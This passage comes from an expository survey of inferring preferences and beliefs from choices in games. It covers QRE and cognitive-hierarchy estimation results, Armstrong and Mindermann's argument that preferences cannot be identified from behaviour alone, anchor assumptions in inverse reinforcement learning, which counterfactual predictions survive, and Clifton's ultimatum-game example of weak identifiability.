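| **QRE** | None | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| **QRE** | Uniform | 8.27 | 0.10 | 12.96 | 0.15 |
| **Cognitive hierarchy** | Uniform | 1.93 | 0.08 | 5.86 | 0.11 |
| **QRE** | Rich rule | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| **Cognitive hierarchy** | Rich rule | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| **None** | Rich rule | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

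The rich rule helps because non-strategic players' choices can also reveal the value of a unit. Suppose a player picks the action with the highest possible payoff. The best outcome of action A gives her 10 units and no payment, and the best outcome of action B gives her 4 units and a payment of 24. She picks A only if a unit is worth more than 4 to her. A player who chooses at random picks A equally often whatever a unit is worth to her, so her choices reveal nothing about its value.

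When the true value was 5, the rich rule alone estimated it about as well as QRE did, although it includes no beliefs about the other player. But its error in predicted welfare was more than twice as large. Predicting welfare in a new game requires accurate predictions of choices as well as an accurate estimate of the value.

The behavioural assumptions alone probably don't explain the very large errors at a true value of 5. The researchers drew the units from a range that shrinks as the true value rises, so that true value × units always lies between 0 and the game's highest payoff. Apart from the scale of the units, the estimation problem is therefore the same at every true value, and the percentage error should be about the same. The error was about the same for the models with the rich rule, but for Nash equilibrium it was about 50 times as large at 5 as at 80.

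The most likely explanation is that the computer's search often failed to find the best-fitting value. Chui and colleagues report this problem for another non-strategic rule, where the search often returned a value that fitted worse than the true one. The errors at 80 may better show how much a wrong behavioural model distorts the estimates, unless the search started near the right answer. Even there, the cognitive hierarchy with the rich rule was clearly more accurate than Nash equilibrium or QRE, but not clearly more accurate than the version with uniform level-0 players.

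The ranking of the models also depended on the games. In another version of the experiment, the researchers used only games in which players at neighbouring levels of reasoning would behave differently. Chui reports that no model was significantly more accurate than any other in this version, although such games should have made behaviour easier to infer.

The experiment is less informative about how people reason. Chui and colleagues estimated QRE with non-strategic players in two ways, one of which used the observed choice frequencies as players' beliefs. For a true value of 5, both methods gave an estimate of about 4.9, but the estimated share of non-strategic players was 87 per cent with one and 53 per cent with the other. An analyst may not need to know which method is right to estimate the value, but does need to know to estimate how many people predict their opponents.

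These results all assume that everyone has the same value for the good. In most auctions the bidders' values differ, so the analyst has to separate differences in value from differences in reasoning. The researchers also constructed the "true" value from the points on the screen. If a participant cared about the other player's points, her real utility was different, and a model that recovered the hidden value exactly would still be wrong about what she wanted.

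### When the decision procedure is unknown

Chui and colleagues could rank the models because they knew the true value. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what an observer could learn without knowing either a person's preferences or how she acts on them. They use "planner" to mean any function that turns preferences into behaviour. A person's planner includes her biases and mistakes and, in a game, her beliefs about the other player.

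Without an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, any preferences can explain any behaviour. For any pattern of behaviour, there is a possible model that produces that pattern whatever the person's preferences are. More observations cannot help, because this holds even if the observer already knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

Take a player who always chooses D in the prisoner's dilemma. At least four explanations fit.

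| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| **More money for herself** | Picks the best action for getting what she wants |
| **Less money for herself** | Picks the worst action for getting what she wants |
| **Nothing** | Always picks D |
| **To play D** | Picks the best action for getting what she wants |

Someone trying to help her would give her money under the first explanation and take it away under the second. The logit formula has the same ambiguity, because reversing the signs of λ and every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Researchers avoid this by assuming that λ is positive, which is itself an assumption about how people choose. Assuming equilibrium does not rule out the third explanation. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) points out that any play is a Nash equilibrium if every payoff is zero.

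The first explanation seems much more natural than the others, so one might hope to find it by looking for the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the preferences and the planner. They argue that this does not work, in three steps:

1. Any explanation contains a recipe for the behaviour, which is to apply the planner to the preferences. A description of the behaviour alone is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation.
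2. Explanations such as "she wants nothing and always does this" add very little to a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the preferences and the planner also adds very little, so each explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple.
3. The explanation people would consider reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to specify which behaviours are mistakes.

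Willingness to pay for chocolate illustrates the third step. People will pay more for chocolate if it tastes better, but also if they have just seen a high, unrelated number. Most of us would call the first effect a preference and the second a bias, but we can't make that distinction from a description of behaviour alone.

The third step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest way to describe it might be to say what people want and how they fall short. Even if the reasonable explanation is complex, a simpler one may not exist.

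But the problem of opposite explanations remains even if the third step is wrong. If reversing the signs adds five bits to the program, a standard simplicity rule favours the original by 32 to 1, and no further data will change those odds. The number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and in an unusual enough language the reversed explanation would be the shorter program.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds produce exactly the same records but have different best actions, any method that uses only the records is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. This is because the method must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. The paper notes that the person's own statements, experiments or well-founded assumptions could distinguish the two worlds.

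### Adding assumptions about the procedure

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning preferences from behaviour. People often agree about what others want and when others are making mistakes, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest looking for the smallest set that would be enough to infer preferences.

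One approach is to assume a particular model of how people choose. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes a model with two systems of thought and shows that, under this model, choices from sets of two and three options identify a person's preferences. An option that people rarely choose need not be the one they like least. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) recovers a ranking from choices between two options by assuming that both have some chance of coming to the person's attention at the start.

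A researcher can also assume that some payoffs are known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for inferring preferences from decisions made over time. If the researcher knows how people make decisions, what they expect and how much they value the future, then knowing the payoff of one "anchor" action in each situation is enough to work out the others from the choice frequencies.

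A wrong anchor can fit past choices perfectly and still give wrong predictions. Suppose a training course costs 1 and gives a person a 50 per cent chance of a job worth 4 to her, so the course is worth 1 to her after its cost. An analyst who assumes that the job is worth nothing will infer that she enjoys the course itself enough to make it worth 1 after its cost. Both explanations predict the same choice. If the chance of getting the job rises to 90 per cent, the course becomes worth 2.6 to her, but the analyst will still value it at 1.

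In some settings, the payoffs are fairly obvious, and the researcher can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study that assumed professional tennis players wanted to win each service game. The players' choices of where to serve then revealed how they thought serve location affected their chances of winning, given some further assumptions about the form of those beliefs.

Researchers have also tried to learn the decision procedure from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that a 2019 study that learned the procedure and the preferences in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate think no realistic model of behaviour will be completely correct, so they ask how far people can depart from a model before the inferred preferences become misleading. They also cite experiments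 in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred preferences and more accurate models reduced them.

Several recent methods try to address the same problem. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates payoffs and precision together in zero-sum games, but assumes QRE. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) chooses the utilities under which players could have gained least by changing their own actions. In a simulated market, this method stayed accurate when play was not exactly in equilibrium, while an existing method gave degenerate estimates. It still needs some restriction on the utilities, because setting them all to zero would leave players nothing to gain, whatever they had chosen.

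*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the whole set of payoffs that fit exact or approximate equilibrium play. Picking one payoff table would hide the others that also fit, whereas with the whole set an analyst can check whether every table leads to the same prediction.

### Which predictions survive

Two explanations that fit the same data can still agree about some new situations. In the earlier single-game example, three sets of utilities and beliefs all gave a player log-odds of 1 for choosing action 1. The table below shows the predicted probability that she chooses action 1 under each set after various changes, with the precision set to 1. In the last column, any belief would fit her original choices, and the table uses 0.2.

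| | Utility differences −1 and 3, belief 0.5 | Utility differences −2 and 2, belief 0.75 | Utility differences 1 and 1, belief 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same game, same belief** | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| **Bonus of 1 for action 1, whatever he does** | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| **Bonus of 1 for action 1 only if he also plays 1** | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| **New opponent who she knows plays 1 nine times in ten** | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

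All three must agree in the first row because they are observationally equivalent. They also agree in the second row because a bonus *t* for an action adds λt to its log-odds whatever the player believes. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020) cites a more general result, that the effects of adding fixed amounts to payoffs are identified although the full model is not.

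To apply this result to real money, the analyst must know λ in units of money, which the payments in Chui and colleagues' design provide. The player's belief must also stay the same. If the other player hears about the bonus, he may expect her to choose action 1 more often and change his own choice, and she may anticipate this. *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (2026) makes the general point that an analyst must specify how outcomes arise in a new situation before predicting anything about it.

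In the third row, the effect of the bonus depends on how likely she thinks he is to play 1, so the analyst needs to know her belief. In the fourth row, the analyst knows her new belief but needs to know her utility differences in each column.

If the decision procedure is also unknown, only the first row still holds. A player who always flips the same weighted coin, for example, would choose action 1 with probability 0.73 in every row. Even the first row holds only if she keeps using the same procedure.

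Predicting a player's welfare requires more than any of these, because terms in her payoff that depend only on other players' actions never affect her choices. Chui and colleagues could predict welfare because their payoff formula, value × units + payment, rules out any such term beyond the units and payments in the table.

Some methods therefore aim for less than the true payoffs. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for payoffs that lead to approximately the same best responses as the true ones. Such payoffs are enough to predict a player's reactions but not to judge what is good for her, and even they may be impossible to find if the observer has seen responses to only one strategy.

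Changes in the environment can make behaviour unpredictable even when the analyst knows what the decision maker wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI systems that maximise a known utility and have correct beliefs about the effects of their decisions in the environment where they were observed. In one example, a system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. If patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure, the analyst can infer from past behaviour only that the system expects the second treatment's average benefit to be between 0.4 lower and 0.8 higher than the first's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and so cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

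### Choosing an offer in the ultimatum game

Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, shows how this kind of ambiguity can cause bargaining to fail. In the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, suppose a proposer offers a share *s* of the money and the responder considers any offer below 0.4 unfair. Her utilities from an unfair offer are

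Accept: s − F

Refuse: I

F measures how much she dislikes being treated unfairly. I is what she expects to gain in later games from a reputation for refusing unfair offers. She accepts an unfair offer only if *s* is greater than F + I, so her past decisions reveal at most the sum of the two. Consider two possible responders:

| | F | I | Lowest offer accepted so far | Lowest offer accepted if there are no later games |
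|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainly dislikes unfairness** | 0.15 | 0.05 | Just above 0.20 | Just above 0.15 |
| **Mainly wants a reputation** | 0.05 | 0.15 | Just above 0.20 | Just above 0.05 |

Both have behaved identically in the past. Now suppose the responder plays one final game with a new proposer, and both players know that nothing will follow from it. Then I is zero, so the smallest acceptable offer depends only on F.

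Let *q* be the probability the proposer gives to the responder mainly wanting a reputation. Both types of responder would accept an offer just above 0.15, which leaves the proposer about 0.85. An offer just above 0.05 would leave him about 0.95, but only the type that mainly wants a reputation would accept it, so its expected value is about 0.95*q*. He prefers the lower offer if *q* is above 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89.

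At *q* = 0.5 he makes the higher offer and she accepts. At *q* = 0.9 he makes the lower one, and if she is the type who dislikes unfairness, she refuses and both get nothing. He can't correct his mistake by studying more of her past games, because every decision he observes is equally likely from either type, so *q* never changes.

Clifton chose the prior of 0.9 to produce a bad outcome. If nine in ten such responders did mainly want a reputation, the low offer would be a reasonable gamble, although it would raise the proposer's expected payoff only from 0.85 to 0.855. A proposer risks becoming confident in one explanation because it fits the data well, without noticing that another fits equally well. A proposer unsure of his prior would do better to make the higher offer, since he would give up at most 0.10 if he is wrong, whereas he could lose 0.85 with the lower one.

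If the responder has ever received an offer of 0.10 in a game that she knew was final and private, her answer shows which of the two types she is. Moving from repeated games to a final one changes I but not F, much as the exclusion restriction lets a researcher change a player's belief but not her utility.

Such evidence may be hard to get because, as Clifton points out, players sometimes deliberately act to conceal their private information. A responder who cares only about money benefits from appearing to hate unfairness, so she may refuse a low offer even in a supposedly final game if she suspects that a future proposer is watching.
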